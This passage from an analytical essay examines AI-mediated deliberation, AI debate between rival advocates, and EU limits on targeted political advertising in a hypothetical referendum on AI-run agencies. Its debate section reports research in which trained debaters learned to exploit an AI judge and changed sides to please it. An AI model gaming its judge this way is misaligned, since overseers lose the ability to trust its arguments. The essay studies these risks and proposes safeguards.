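Omissions become harder to notice as groups grow, because nobody can compare a statement with 1,000 opinions. The same paper proposes working in stages. A hundred tables of ten people would each agree on a statement, and the system would combine these into ten regional statements and then into one. People could check the result at every stage, and an attack at one table would have limited reach. But if each stage kept only the majority's view, 216 of the 1,000 people could determine the final statement (six people at each of six tables in each of six regions). A system that preserved minority views at every stage would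 avoid this, but researchers have so far tested the Habermas Machine only in small groups.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) proposes a way to make omissions visible. Software would link each clause of a statement to the contributions behind it and test each link by removing a contribution and regenerating the statement. Participants could challenge clauses that misrepresented them, normally up to three per round, and people would have the final say on the text. This is still a design without test results.

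### Who controls the settings

The operator of a tool chooses the question, the model, its instructions and the rule for combining opinions, and small changes to these can greatly affect the result. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a statement from the same opinions, using other AI models as judges. A single model told to be specific wrote the most practical statements, while Habermolt's usual process produced vaguer statements that best represented the participants. An operator could exploit this trade-off before a referendum by producing a vague statement that nearly everyone might endorse, such as "AI should serve the public under human oversight". The government could then present that endorsement as support for a standing power not mentioned in the statement.

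An operator can also run the tool repeatedly and publish only the result it likes, because language models give different answers each time. If three runs in ten produce a statement that leans towards yes, the chance of getting at least one in ten runs is

$$1 - 0.7^{10} \approx 97\%.$$

Every opinion in the published run would be genuine, and no participant could tell that the other runs had happened.

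To prevent manipulation, organisers could publish the model version, the instructions and the rule for combining opinions before collecting any, and commit to a fixed number of runs. The yes and no campaigns could then rerun the tool on the same anonymised opinions with a model they chose. If their statements differed on a point that mattered to the vote, the official statement would be weak evidence of agreement on that point. This check requires sharing what people wrote, so organisers would have to ask for permission at the start and remove identifying details.

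## Whether agreement reached through AI tools is authentic

Suppose organisers keep out fake accounts and hidden instructions. A government that wants to cite the resulting agreement before a referendum will still have to show that it belongs to the people who took part. "Authentic" agreement can mean at least four things:

- *Real participants.* Every opinion came from a person entitled to take part.
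- *Faithful wording.* The statement reflects what those people think.
- *Understood reasons.* They accept it for reasons they could explain.
- *Mutual engagement.* They reached it by answering one another's arguments.

An agreement can have some of these qualities without the others. The signatories of a petition are real but may never have spoken to each other, and people who have argued all evening may approve a summary that misstates their views.

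### What the experiments measured

In the Habermas Machine experiments, Tessler and colleagues used real participants and tested fairly thoroughly whether the statements' wording was faithful to participants' views, for example by measuring how much weight the statements gave minority opinions. They recorded whether people endorsed a statement, but people can endorse a statement without understanding the reasons for it. The design excluded mutual engagement, because participants never spoke to each other.

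*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* reports that, in surveys after the experiments, participants often said they had learned about other viewpoints and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt one. Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, objects in *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, that the experiments did not test whether people came to respect or understand their opponents. Without such tests, he argues, nobody can rule out an "illusion of consensus".

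People's impressions are a poor substitute for these tests. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), groups of three chatted for five minutes about dividing money among charities, with $7,200 of real donations at stake. In the larger of the two experiments, 225 groups each held one discussion without a facilitator and two with different AI facilitators. Participants preferred having a facilitator, often because it made them feel included, but they took slightly fewer turns with one (14 per discussion, compared with 15) and didn't share the turns more evenly.

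The facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, which was already high, but they did change where some of the money went. The Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less with one facilitator and 3.8 points less with the other. Parisi and colleagues suspect the AI gave unusual proposals more weight by repeating them in its summaries. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it needs replication, but people reported more trust in the process under the same conditions that produced the shifts.

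Agreement among real participants may not be authentic if AI agents join the discussion. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had mixed groups of people and agents describe an abstract shape to random partners over 40 rounds. Agreement was about equally strong whether agents made up 12.5% or 75% of the group. But groups with few agents settled on words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while groups dominated by agents settled on "triangle" and "asymmetrical". The task was not political, but it shows that the strength of an agreement is not evidence of whether people or agents shaped it. Simulations without people are an even worse guide to human agreement. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) found that AI agents overstated how far humans had agreed.

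### Agreement as a target

Tessler and colleagues designed the Habermas Machine "with the goal of maximizing group approval ratings". Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that this makes agreement a required output. A discussion can end with people discovering that they want incompatible things, but that outcome is a failure for a machine built to produce agreement. He also objects that participants work alone, so nobody has to defend a position to someone who rejects it. He attributes changes of opinion to a text chosen for its acceptability rather than to argument between equals.

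The evidence partly supports him. Groups whose members only read each other's opinions did not converge, so the mediator's statement probably contributed to agreement. Nobody has established whether it helped people see each other's reasons or just gave them comfortable wording. But his claim that the process cannot end without agreement is too strong. Most groups were still not unanimous at the end, and the developers suggest that a statement could set out what a group agrees on and what it does not. Training the mediator to win approval may discourage such statements, which is a reason to change the training.

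Palomo Hernández also calls the machine's approach to fairness utilitarian, arguing that it adds up predicted approval and picks the highest total. That describes an earlier system from 2022 better than the Habermas Machine, which combines rankings. He acknowledges that many of his criticisms also apply to deliberation run by humans.

Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but doubts that a consensus generator fits Habermas's theory. As Zaghouani summarises the argument, Habermas treats consensus as a precondition for honest discussion and does not want discussion organised to produce it. Palomo Hernández similarly reads the precondition as openness to agreement. People who listen and argue are deliberating even if they still disagree, but people who enter a debate only to impose their view are not. A system that searches for acceptable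 wording can produce agreement even if nobody was open to persuasion.

This seems a fair reading of Habermas, but voters' consent does not depend on his theory. The reading is useful for a referendum because it distinguishes persuading people from finding words they will accept. Suppose opponents of the AI-run agencies endorse a statement. If they do so because somebody answered their worry about appeals, their endorsement is evidence of what they think of the proposal. If they do so because the new draft no longer mentions appeals, it shows only that they accept the draft's wording.

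*On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that chatbots are not proper participants in Habermas's sense, because they adapt to what users write without reconsidering their own norms. This is a strong objection to AI representatives that argue on people's behalf, but a weaker one to AI mediators, which, like a person chairing a meeting, do not need to take a side.

### Depoliticisation

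Oleart and Palomo Hernández, whose critique Zaghouani also summarises, argue that using technology to fix democracy takes the politics out of it and bypasses the organisations that connect citizens to the state. In the running example, a public-sector union might be the only body with the staff to work out how AI-run agencies would handle benefit claims. Thousands of people typing their opinions separately cannot do that research, and a government that listens to a summary of those opinions instead of to the union avoids its best-informed opponent.

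This criticism also applies to deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies, which recruit people as individuals too. To support it, critics would need evidence that people who use these tools become less active in unions or parties, or that governments listen to those bodies less. During a referendum, the yes and no campaigns keep the conflict in public view as long as the tool runs alongside them. Designers can help by letting organised groups submit objections that every participant sees, but this won't help if the government replaces the campaign with an AI consultation.

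### Parts of democracy that should stay human

Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, judge AI tools by six things democracy should do: give people equal standing, let them authorise those who hold power, involve them in public life, give losers a reason to accept defeat, let people change their views through contact with opponents, and pool what they know. An accurate summary of thousands of submissions could help with all six. AI representatives could not do so, however well they predicted their users' choices, because the users would no longer take part or meet anyone who disagreed with them.

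Their argument about losers matters most for ratification. Someone who loses a vote can see how the count produced the result, but someone who dislikes a statement written by a language model has less reason to accept it, because they cannot reconstruct why it won or rule out bias and tampering. The Habermas Machine avoids part of this problem by having people rank the last few statements themselves, though they still cannot inspect why they were shown those statements and not others. Publishing the model and its settings might make the run repeatable, but it would not explain why those statements were chosen.

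The objection is close to decisive against letting a tool's output transfer power, since the losers would have to obey the new authority. It is much weaker against using a tool to draft a proposal, because people who dislike the draft can still vote no.

Lazar and Manuali also suspect that the experiments make the tools look more effective than they are. Participants discussed questions that mostly did not affect them directly, in settings that encouraged compromise, and almost any method of deliberation would look good under those conditions. The charity experiment involved real money, but nobody's job or benefits depended on the result.

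### The developers' reply

Tessler and his co-authors reply in *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* by citing James Fishkin's point that procedures struggle to combine wide participation, political equality and careful deliberation. A referendum counts millions of votes equally but does not require anyone to think about the question, while a deliberative poll gives a few hundred people time to think and leaves everyone else out. AI mediation might ease this trade-off by handling many more opinions and combining them under a voting rule that people can inspect and change. It could also supply information during the discussion.

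They also defend private participation, since people may be more candid when nobody is watching. They present the statements as proposals that people can criticise, revise or reject. They concede that online tools may build less trust and empathy than meeting in person, and that simply enlarging the groups while maximising endorsement could produce short, bland statements.

Like AI tools, human mediators and officials who draft ballot questions choose what to present and how to word it. If selection alone made an agreement inauthentic, almost no large group could reach an authentic one.

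What changes with AI is how errors add up. Lazar and Manuali point out that the biases of many human summarisers tend to cancel out. Suppose 100 facilitators each shift their group's result by a random amount, typically 5 points in either direction. If their biases are independent, the typical shift in the overall average is

$$\frac{5}{\sqrt{100}} = 0.5 \text{ points}.$$

If a single model shifts the result 5 points towards yes in every group, the whole consultation shifts by 5 points. But organisers can test a model on the same opinions hundreds of times before the consultation opens, which they could hardly ask of a human facilitator.

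### Checks on the agreement

Organisers could give the same opinions to a human mediator, as well as letting each campaign rerun the tool with its own model. People from both campaigns would then judge what each statement implies for the ballot question, without knowing which mediator wrote it. They should compare the positions as well as the level of agreement, because in the charity experiment the money shifted without a significant change in agreement.

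The choice of model can greatly affect how strongly a group agrees. When agents made up a third of the groups in the shape experiment, replacing their model with a smaller one raised the strength of agreement from 0.53 to 0.73 on the study's similarity measure. Matching statements from several models are weaker evidence than they appear. The agents all ran on one model and began with far more similar descriptions than the people did, and even models from different companies may have been trained on much of the same text. Including a human mediator helps expose a bias that the models share.

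Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments gave their final judgement at the end of a 15-minute round. Before a referendum, organisers could test whether endorsement survives time and objection by asking the same people again four weeks later. A random half would first read the best objection, written by the opposing campaign, and a short reply. The rest would read something neutral. If 80% endorsed the statement at first, and 74% of the neutral group and 52% of the objection group still did four weeks later, time would account for a fall of 6 points and the objection for another 22. Most of the original support would have lasted the month, but much of it would depend on people not having heard the other side.

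Some fading is normal, since most of the policy shifts in the Dallas deliberative poll had disappeared ten months later. Organisers should also report how many people did not answer the second time, because people who regret their endorsement may be less willing to return.

Zaghouani's untested design would link contributions to clauses, so participants could look up which clauses their own contribution influenced. Matching similar text is not enough to establish these links. Lazar and Manuali note that common measures of summary quality count overlapping words, so a missing "not" may barely change the score. "Agencies should decide claims without an official" and "agencies should not decide claims without an official" would be scored as nearly identical.

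Zaghouani's test of removing a contribution is better, but it can also mislead. If 300 people asked for a right of appeal, removing any one request would change nothing, even though together the requests produced the clause. Organisers would have to remove all 300 and repeat the test several times to allow for random variation in the wording.

Zaghouani would require every statement to include at least one minority criticism and a line naming the conflicts that remain. In *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, Weinberg (2026) proposes disqualifying any tool that preserves dissenting and uncommon views less well than human summarisers do. He also wants participants to correct a summary before officials receive it. No established international standard yet sets such requirements.

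The record should include people who stay silent. About a fifth of the participants never posted in the human discussions that the AI agents replayed. If 64 of 100 people endorse a statement, 16 reject it and 20 don't respond, a government could announce 80% agreement among those who answered, even though only 64% of all participants agreed.

### A vague statement that nearly everyone endorses

An agreement could pass all of these checks and still be empty because the people who endorse it interpret it differently. In an invented example, 100 people, 46 who support the AI-run agencies and 54 who oppose them, consider the earlier statement "AI should serve the public under human oversight". Supporters take "human oversight" to mean that officials audit the agencies once a year, while opponents take it to mean that an official approves each decision. The organisers then ask those who endorsed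 the statement whether it would let an agency stop someone's benefit without an official's approval.

| | Supporters | Opponents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took part | 46 | 54 | 100 |
| Endorsed the statement | 42 | 45 | 87 |
| Endorsed it and think an agency could stop the benefit alone | 40 | 2 | 42 |
| Endorsed it and think an official must approve first | 2 | 43 | 45 |

The statement has 87% support, but its supporters split 42 to 45 on what it allows. Lazar and Manuali suggest that AI-generated statements may win approval because they are "vague enough to obscure disagreement". Weinberg gives a similar hypothetical in which people disagree about whether to fund rural clinics or urban hospitals, and an AI summarizes their views as broad agreement on "expanding healthcare infrastructure".

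Both sides used the phrase, so several models might well choose it, and organisers could trace it to genuine contributions. People might still endorse it a month later, with each side endorsing its own interpretation. Even the record of dissent would show only the 13 people who withheld their endorsement. An objection might expose the ambiguity, but only if the person objecting had noticed it.

The question about stopping a benefit exposes the ambiguity. Organisers could therefore add a few concrete cases to every statement and ask people what the statement would permit in each. Both campaigns should help choose the cases, because a government could pick ones on which everyone agrees. If the answers divide along the same lines as the referendum, the organisers should replace the statement with specific alternatives and report support for each.

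Some vagueness is legitimate. Constitutions often contain broad phrases, and people who disagree about the details can agree to let courts settle them. That works when everyone knows who will interpret the phrases and trusts them to be independent. In this example, the government might interpret "human oversight" itself after gaining the power that the phrase was supposed to limit.

### Advising a ratification without replacing the vote

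Lazar and Manuali would keep language models "well clear" of formal democratic decisions, but they see a role for them in informal public debate, where they could help people find information and learn what others think. Using them to draft advice for a referendum is closer to a formal decision, but it is defensible if voters can see how organisers produced the advice and remain free to ignore it. An AI-mediated consultation could show which parts of the proposal people misunderstand, which safeguards both sides want, and which conflicts no wording will resolve. If the agreement passes the checks, parliament would have good reason to amend the proposal before putting it to voters.

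The company that supplies the mediator should have no stake in the result. A firm that hopes to build the AI-run agencies could gain from a statement that makes them sound acceptable, even if nobody deliberately biased its model.

An agreement that passed the checks would still not be a substitute for a vote, because endorsing a statement is not consent. People who stayed away have not agreed to anything, and those who took part may have thought they were only helping to improve a text. Even if every voter took part, approving a text would still differ from giving it legal force. The organisers would still have to hold a referendum, asking each person whether the proposal should take effect and counting the answers.

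## Competing AI advocates

An AI mediator drafts wording that both sides can accept, so it may leave out the strongest objections. Organisers could instead give each side its own AI system and let people hear the two argue. In an AI debate, two systems defend opposite answers before a judge, who decides between them. Researchers usually compare this with consultancy, in which the judge hears only one system argue for an assigned answer. A voter alone with a campaign chatbot is in much the same position as that judge. In a ratification, the judges would be assembly members or ordinary voters, who could question one AI advocate for the AI-run agencies and one against them.

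### Why a lie should be harder to defend than to expose

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to train AI systems that know more than their human supervisors. Two agents answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judges which agent gave the most true and useful information, and one agent's win is the other's loss. The proposal depends on the claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

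"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which one agent recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other recommends Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards it until the first agent points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. The second agent replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to follow the points the agents raise, and doesn't need to think of the passport problem alone.

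A formula shows what the opponent adds. Let $H$ equal 1 when the judge accepts a claim $q$. A single adviser succeeds if there is any argument $x$ that the judge accepts:

$$\exists x\; H(q,x)=1.$$

With an opponent, the argument has to survive every possible reply $y$:

$$\exists x\,\forall y\; H(q,x,y)=1.$$

Many false claims have an argument that sounds convincing alone. Far fewer should have one that survives the best reply.

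An opponent can also reduce a huge claim to something the judge can check. Suppose the yes advocate claims a total saving across 1,024 benefit offices, and the no advocate disputes it. The yes advocate must give a figure for each half of the offices. If the total is false, at least one of those two figures is false too, and the no advocate disputes that one. After ten rounds of halving, one office remains, and the judge only has to check that office's accounts. Irving and colleagues describe the same method for counting prime numbers.

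This reasoning assumes that both agents argue as well as possible and that the judge can inspect the evidence. As Irving and colleagues note, nobody can usefully debate a coin toss if the coin stays hidden. Organisers can let voters inspect an office's accounts, but they cannot show them how a future government will use a standing power. An ideal debate also follows one line of argument, and an agent that changes the subject loses. Voters in a referendum usually weigh several considerations, so each major disputed claim would need its own debate.

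*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) raised two doubts that matter for politics. Lying may not be harder than refuting a lie when claims are difficult to check, and people may not be able to judge debaters who are better than they are at persuasion and deception.

### When rival parties reveal the facts

Economists have studied a similar contest in which interested parties can withhold facts but cannot invent them, because the decision maker can verify whatever they disclose. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) examines when competition between such parties reveals all the relevant information. According to Gentzkow and Kamenica's summary, it does so if, whatever the truth is, at least one party wants it known.

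Suppose an audit has measured how often the agencies' software wrongly stops a benefit. The no campaign will publish the error rate if it is high, and the yes campaign will if it is low. A sceptical voter might not need the no campaign, since a government that refuses to publish its own audit probably has something to hide. But only voters who know the audit exists can draw that inference. Milgrom and Roberts conclude that competition is not generally enough for a decision maker who is unsophisticated or poorly informed, although it helps if the competitors' interests are strongly opposed.

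Neither condition holds automatically in a referendum. The government may have the only copy of the audit, in which case the "No" advocate cannot reveal it. AI persuaders also invent facts, as the UK experiments showed. Organisers would have to give both advocates the same official documents and require a source for every factual claim.

### What happened when people judged the debates

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports that in earlier experiments, debates of one or two turns did not significantly improve people's answers to questions about a text. The paper's own debates were longer and let judges respond between turns. These debates did beat consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer. However, the debaters could quote from a text that the judges had not read, an advantage that AI advocates in a referendum might lack.

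Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on claims about COVID-19, where people already had strong beliefs. They recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views of the pandemic and half sceptical. Each judge assessed several claims, sometimes after questioning two copies of GPT-4o that argued opposite sides and sometimes after questioning only one. In the single-adviser format, called consultancy, the adviser argued for the true answer about half the time. Debate raised the share of correct judgments from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%.

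The consultancy average hides a large difference between good and bad advice. Rahman and colleagues report separate results for judges who initially agreed with their adviser and those who initially disagreed, and the last two rows below combine those groups.

| What the judge heard | Sessions | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two opposed advisers | 448 | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| One adviser arguing for the true answer | 218 | 61.9% | 83.9% |
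| One adviser arguing for the false answer | 230 | 60.9% | 37.4% |

A single truthful adviser helped more than a debate, because nobody argued against the truth. Debate limits the harm when a single adviser would have argued for a false answer. On these figures, a single adviser would help more than a debate only if it argued for the true answer more than about 70% of the time. Voters have no way to know whether a campaign's chatbot does so that often.

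The benefit of debate differed between mainstream and sceptical judges. Mainstream judges switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies. Sceptical judges improved under both formats, and debate's final lead of 4.7 points among them could be due to chance.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment on less familiar topics. It collected 507 judgments on ten scientific topics, such as supersonic aircraft and 3D-printed organs. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements, and each person judged only one exchange. The share of correct answers rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate. It fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy, but that change was not statistically significant.

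The gain within the debate group is better established than debate's lead over consultancy. The debate group started below 50%, so it had more room to improve, and even guessing again at random would have raised its score. Judging by the percentages, one group had roughly 90 judges and the other 80, so the 9-point difference in their final scores has a margin of error of about 15 points. No subject experts had checked the statements.

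### Several judges instead of one

Combining judgments produced the best results. When Carro and colleagues grouped the judges and counted votes, accuracy rose from 43.1% before debate to 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the judge's stated confidence raised it from 45.8% to 65.3%. These gains are about what simple arithmetic predicts. If three people judge independently and each is right 57.6% of the time, the majority will be right with probability

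$$0.576^3 + 3 \times 0.576^2 \times 0.424 \approx 61\%.$$

Group discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. An assembly could therefore have its members vote privately on a disputed fact straight after the debate. Weighting votes by confidence would be acceptable in an advisory vote like this, but not in the ratification itself, where every vote must count equally. Confidence weighting would also reward a campaign for making people more certain of a mistake. In the COVID-19 experiment, mainstream judges who stayed wrong became more confident after consultancy than after debate.

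Adding judges, like enlarging an assembly, does not correct a mistake they all share, such as one they picked up from the same misleading transcript. In the 2026 experiment, panels of seven AI judges were no more accurate than panels of three. In panels of copies of one model, judges in a correct minority gave up their view more often than judges in a mistaken minority corrected theirs.

Voters would still have to decide even if an AI judged the debate, because debate does not make every AI judge more accurate. It made GPT-5.2 more accurate but cut the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%.

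### Questions with no correct answer

The people in these experiments judged statements that were true or false. Voters in a referendum also have to judge some factual claims, such as how many claims the software wrongly rejected in a trial. But they must also decide whether faster decisions are worth losing a human official, and debate cannot make their answers to that question more accurate. Carro and colleagues left political questions for a separate paper because they would need other measures, such as bias and fairness.

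Their earlier work, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), comes closer, though it used an AI judge instead of people. It covered 145 moral dilemmas and contested questions. When both sides wrote at the same time, the judge chose the same answer to a given question about 85% of the time, whichever models were arguing. The judge's own leaning apparently decided most of the debates. If human voters behave similarly, a debate about values may not change most of their minds. That would not be a failure if they had understood the other side, but a vote count cannot show whether they had.

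People may also rethink less when AI systems argue for them. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), participants changed their preferences on AI safety policies more when they discussed the issue directly than when an agent interviewed them and then spoke for them. They also preferred agents that argued more assertively on their behalf. Campaigns would prefer assertive agents too, so organisers should expect advocates that concede little.

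For political questions, people's considered opinion would be a better measure. Organisers could show half of a deliberative poll's participants an AI debate before the weekend of deliberation, then check whether that half began the weekend closer to the whole sample's final views. They could also ask participants to state the best argument against their own position.

### Whether opposed persuasion cancels out

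Some people expect rival campaigns to neutralise each other, which would make formal debates unnecessary. In the running example, 46% of voters support the AI-run agencies before any campaign. If the yes campaign reaches a share $r_y$ of voters and moves them by $d_y$ points, while the no campaign reaches $r_n$ and moves them by $d_n$, the result is

$$46 + r_y d_y - r_n d_n.$$

Suppose support starts at 46%, and two opposing campaigns each reach half the voters and shift support among them by 10 points. Overall support stays at 46% whether or not the two halves overlap. If they don't overlap, support is 56% in one half and 36% in the other, and no voter has compared the two campaigns' arguments. Ending at 46% is not necessarily a success either, because honest deliberation might have led to a different result.

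The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested opposing messages in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007). A frame presents an issue by stressing one consideration, such as free speech or public safety in the case of an extremist rally. Participants saw different combinations of frames about such a rally and about limits on urban growth. Competition changed the influence of frames but did not eliminate it. A frame's effect depended more on its strength than on how often people encountered it.

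Equal airtime for both campaigns would therefore not guarantee a balanced outcome. The message "Your benefit will arrive in two days" may persuade more people than a warning about parliamentary control, however often the no campaign repeats the warning. A frame counts as strong here if people find it convincing, even if it is misleading.

In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman found that when days or weeks separated competing messages, most people gave more weight to the latest one. People who had thought carefully about the first message tended to stick with it. A campaign that speaks last before a referendum may therefore gain an advantage unrelated to its arguments. Presenting both sides in the same session removes that advantage.

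### Rules for the exchange

Speaking order can matter within a session too. Carro and colleagues ran some of their 2025 debates in sequence, so the second speaker could answer the first in each round and had the last word. In five of the six pairings of models, the AI judge favoured the second speaker, who won well over 162 of the 290 debates in each pairing. Without any bias, the second speaker would usually have won between 128 and 162.

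In the 2026 experiment, both debaters wrote each turn at the same time, having seen only the earlier rounds. The researchers also made a second version of every debate with the arguments in the opposite order. Organisers of a referendum could do the same and show each version to half the voters. Swapping balances the effect of order across the electorate, although an individual voter may still favour whichever side came last.

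Word limits on both sides also make the contest fairer, because they reduce the advantage of a system that can produce more claims. That advantage was the main source of AI's lead over human experts. Each debater in 2026 had three turns of at most 100 words. However, an accusation may take ten words to make and 200 to answer. Organisers could keep the main exchange short by letting each side link to a longer reply.

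The yes and no campaigns should each brief their own AI advocates, since a government that briefed both sides could choose a weak opponent. The advocates would work from the same official documents and could add evidence before a deadline. Opponents of a proposal often disagree with each other, so a union worried about jobs and a group worried about surveillance might each need an advocate. In that case, the yes and no sides should still get equal total space.

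Voters should also see each advocate's instructions. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested a card that disclosed a chatbot's persuasive aim and exact instructions before a conversation about one of 60 UK policy issues. Persuasion was lower with the card on every issue, by an estimated 2 points or more. Costello and colleagues found no such reduction when they tested disclosure, but their test could have missed a difference of a few points.

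In the original debate proposal, Irving and colleagues wanted judges to vote against any debater caught lying, which would make honesty the best strategy. This rule does not suit ratification, because a lie by either side could force voters to reject a good proposal or accept a bad one. Organisers could instead print the correction beside the false claim and take away the advocate's next turn.

### Unequal advocates with the same blind spots

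Hackenburg and colleagues warn that contests of persuasion could depend on access to the most powerful AI, allowing a campaign with a weaker case to win. The 2025 debates support this concern, since OpenAI's o3 won more than 70% of its contests against three other models even though every model argued both sides of each question. If all voters heard both advocates but the yes system moved them 5 points further than the no system, the agencies would get 51%, the same as in the original one-sided campaign.

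Using one model for both sides would equalise their ability but also give them the same gaps in knowledge. Suppose each advocate has a 20% chance of missing an important fact. If their omissions are independent, both will miss it 4% of the time. If three quarters of each advocate's omissions come from shared gaps in training data, both will miss it about 15% of the time. The judge would then see the two sides argue vigorously, with no sign that a fact was missing.

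Models from separate developers should share fewer gaps, but they are unlikely to be equally persuasive. Organisers could handle both problems by having each model argue yes for half the voters and no for the other half. Swapping the order as well would make four versions of the debate, which organisers would assign to voters at random. This still leaves a bias if all the models lean the same way. Carro and colleagues found that models were more persuasive when they defended the position they had favoured beforehand, and models from several companies might all favour AI-run agencies.

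Another remedy is to look for missing arguments directly. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) tested a bot that added missing arguments to ten-minute group chats about AI in healthcare. Across two experiments with about 4,400 people, the bot widened the range of arguments that participants expressed, even when they knew it was AI. Such a bot also misses some arguments, so unions, courts and benefit claimants should be able to submit arguments that both advocates must answer.

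### Arguments fitted to the judge

An AI advocate trained to win may learn to appeal to a judge's prejudices instead of arguing for the truth. Researchers call this judge hacking. Carro and colleagues cite a study in which training through debate improved accuracy in mathematics but also taught the debaters to exploit the AI judge. In the 2025 experiments, models that could choose a side often abandoned the one they had favoured when a description of the judge suggested that the judge would prefer the other.

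In a referendum, each AI advocate argues for a set side, but it could still tailor its arguments to each voter's fears. Publishing a single transcript prevents this, because everyone reads the same arguments and journalists can check them. But it also stops people from asking about their own circumstances. If organisers allow questions, they should keep personal data from the advocates and publish the answers without names. Opposed advocates may still exploit a prejudice that most of the public shares, and neither campaign would gain by challenging it.

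### Voters who hear only one side

The experiments paid people to hear both debaters, but most voters would be free to skip the debate and keep talking to a chatbot that agrees with them. Suppose an official debate completely cancels the yes campaign's effect on those who follow the debate, and that voters reached by the campaign are as likely as others to follow it. If 10% of voters follow the debate, the yes vote falls only from 51% to 50.5%. The majority disappears once 20% follow it, but that many voters are unlikely to follow a long exchange about administrative law.

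*LLM Wardens* (2026) proposes a separate AI system that oversees a conversation and guards the user against manipulation by the persuader, while leaving the decision to the user. Because the warden works inside the original conversation, voters would not have to seek out the other side. But someone has to supply the warden and decide what counts as manipulation, and a government in that role could set the warden to flag only the government's opponents.

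Citizens' assemblies avoid the problem of attendance, because every member can hear both advocates. They also have enough time for the debates. Each session in the COVID-19 experiment took about 11 minutes, so six disputed claims would take a little over an hour. Members could question the advocates, vote privately on each claim and publish the count with the transcript. Voters who never watched a debate could then at least learn which claims members accepted after hearing both advocates.

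## Limits on targeted and automated campaign messages

A debate between AI advocates does not help voters who never watch it, and campaigns can still message those voters privately. Governments can regulate the messages themselves by limiting whom campaigns may target, requiring disclosures, and restricting how campaign software converses with voters. The European Union (EU) has applied rules like these to political advertising since October 2025, so there is now a year of experience with one such law.

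### How targeting works

Targeted messaging means sending people campaign messages selected or written for them, individually or in small groups, from data about them. In the running example, a campaign for the AI-run agencies might go through four steps:

1. *Data.* The campaign gathers ages, postcodes, membership lists and browsing records. Software guesses what is missing, for instance that someone who reads about late pension payments is probably a pensioner.
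2. *Audience selection.* The campaign picks undecided pensioners and excludes people who seem to belong to civil liberties groups.
3. *Tailored text.* A language model writes the pensioners a message about faster payments.
4. *Delivery.* The platform's algorithm shows the message to the people it predicts will respond, who may differ from the people the campaign had in mind.

When a campaign excludes critics from a message's audience, they cannot answer it, and perhaps no one who sees it will notice that it leaves out the loss of parliamentary control.

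### What the EU regulation requires and forbids

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* covers messages from parties, candidates and campaign groups, and messages from anyone else that are "liable and designed to influence" a vote or a law. It applies to referendums as well as elections. It does not regulate content, so its rules are the same for true and false advertisements.

An advertiser may use personal data to target or deliver online political advertising only if it meets three conditions. It must have collected the data from the person concerned, which rules out bought lists. The person must have explicitly agreed to this use, separately from agreeing to any other use. And the advertiser may not profile people using sensitive data such as political opinions, religion or health, including traits inferred from ordinary browsing. In the example, these rules would stop the campaign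 from excluding presumed civil libertarians. Parties and non-profit groups can still write to their own members and subscribers if they do not use personal data to select among them.

Every paid advertisement must carry a label that names the sponsor, the vote it concerns and any use of targeting. A longer notice gives the cost and the source of the money. If the sponsor used targeting, voters must also be able to find out which groups it chose, what kinds of data it used and whether the targeting involved AI. In the three months before a vote, only EU citizens, foreign residents entitled to vote in it and EU organisations not under foreign control may sponsor advertising about it. Fines for breaking the transparency rules can reach 6% of annual income or worldwide turnover, and data protection authorities can fine advertisers for unlawful targeting.

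Official government information is exempt unless it is designed to influence the result. That exception would matter in the running example, where the government wants the power it is informing voters about.

### What happened after October 2025

Google and Meta stopped selling political advertising in the EU. Meta's *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2024) calls the requirements "unworkable" and says that even a redesigned product might not have satisfied regulators. Meta earns its money from personalised advertising, so it has an interest in calling limits on it unworkable. But some of the uncertainty was real. According to its *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*, the European Commission published its guidelines in October 2025, the same month the rules took full effect.

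Meta's ban was easy to evade during Hungary's parliamentary election in April 2026. Alliance4Europe's *The Enforcement Gap* (2026), written with Hungarian researchers, counted 121 paid advertisements from a single Facebook page, all promoting the same five AI-generated videos. Meta classified every one as political and removed individual advertisements, often quickly. In 96% of observed cases, the page's operators republished the same content the day an advertisement ended or the next day. They kept the campaign going for 50 days. Google removed none of the 15 advertisements researchers reported. TikTok found no violation in a network of 105 accounts that the researchers considered coordinated.

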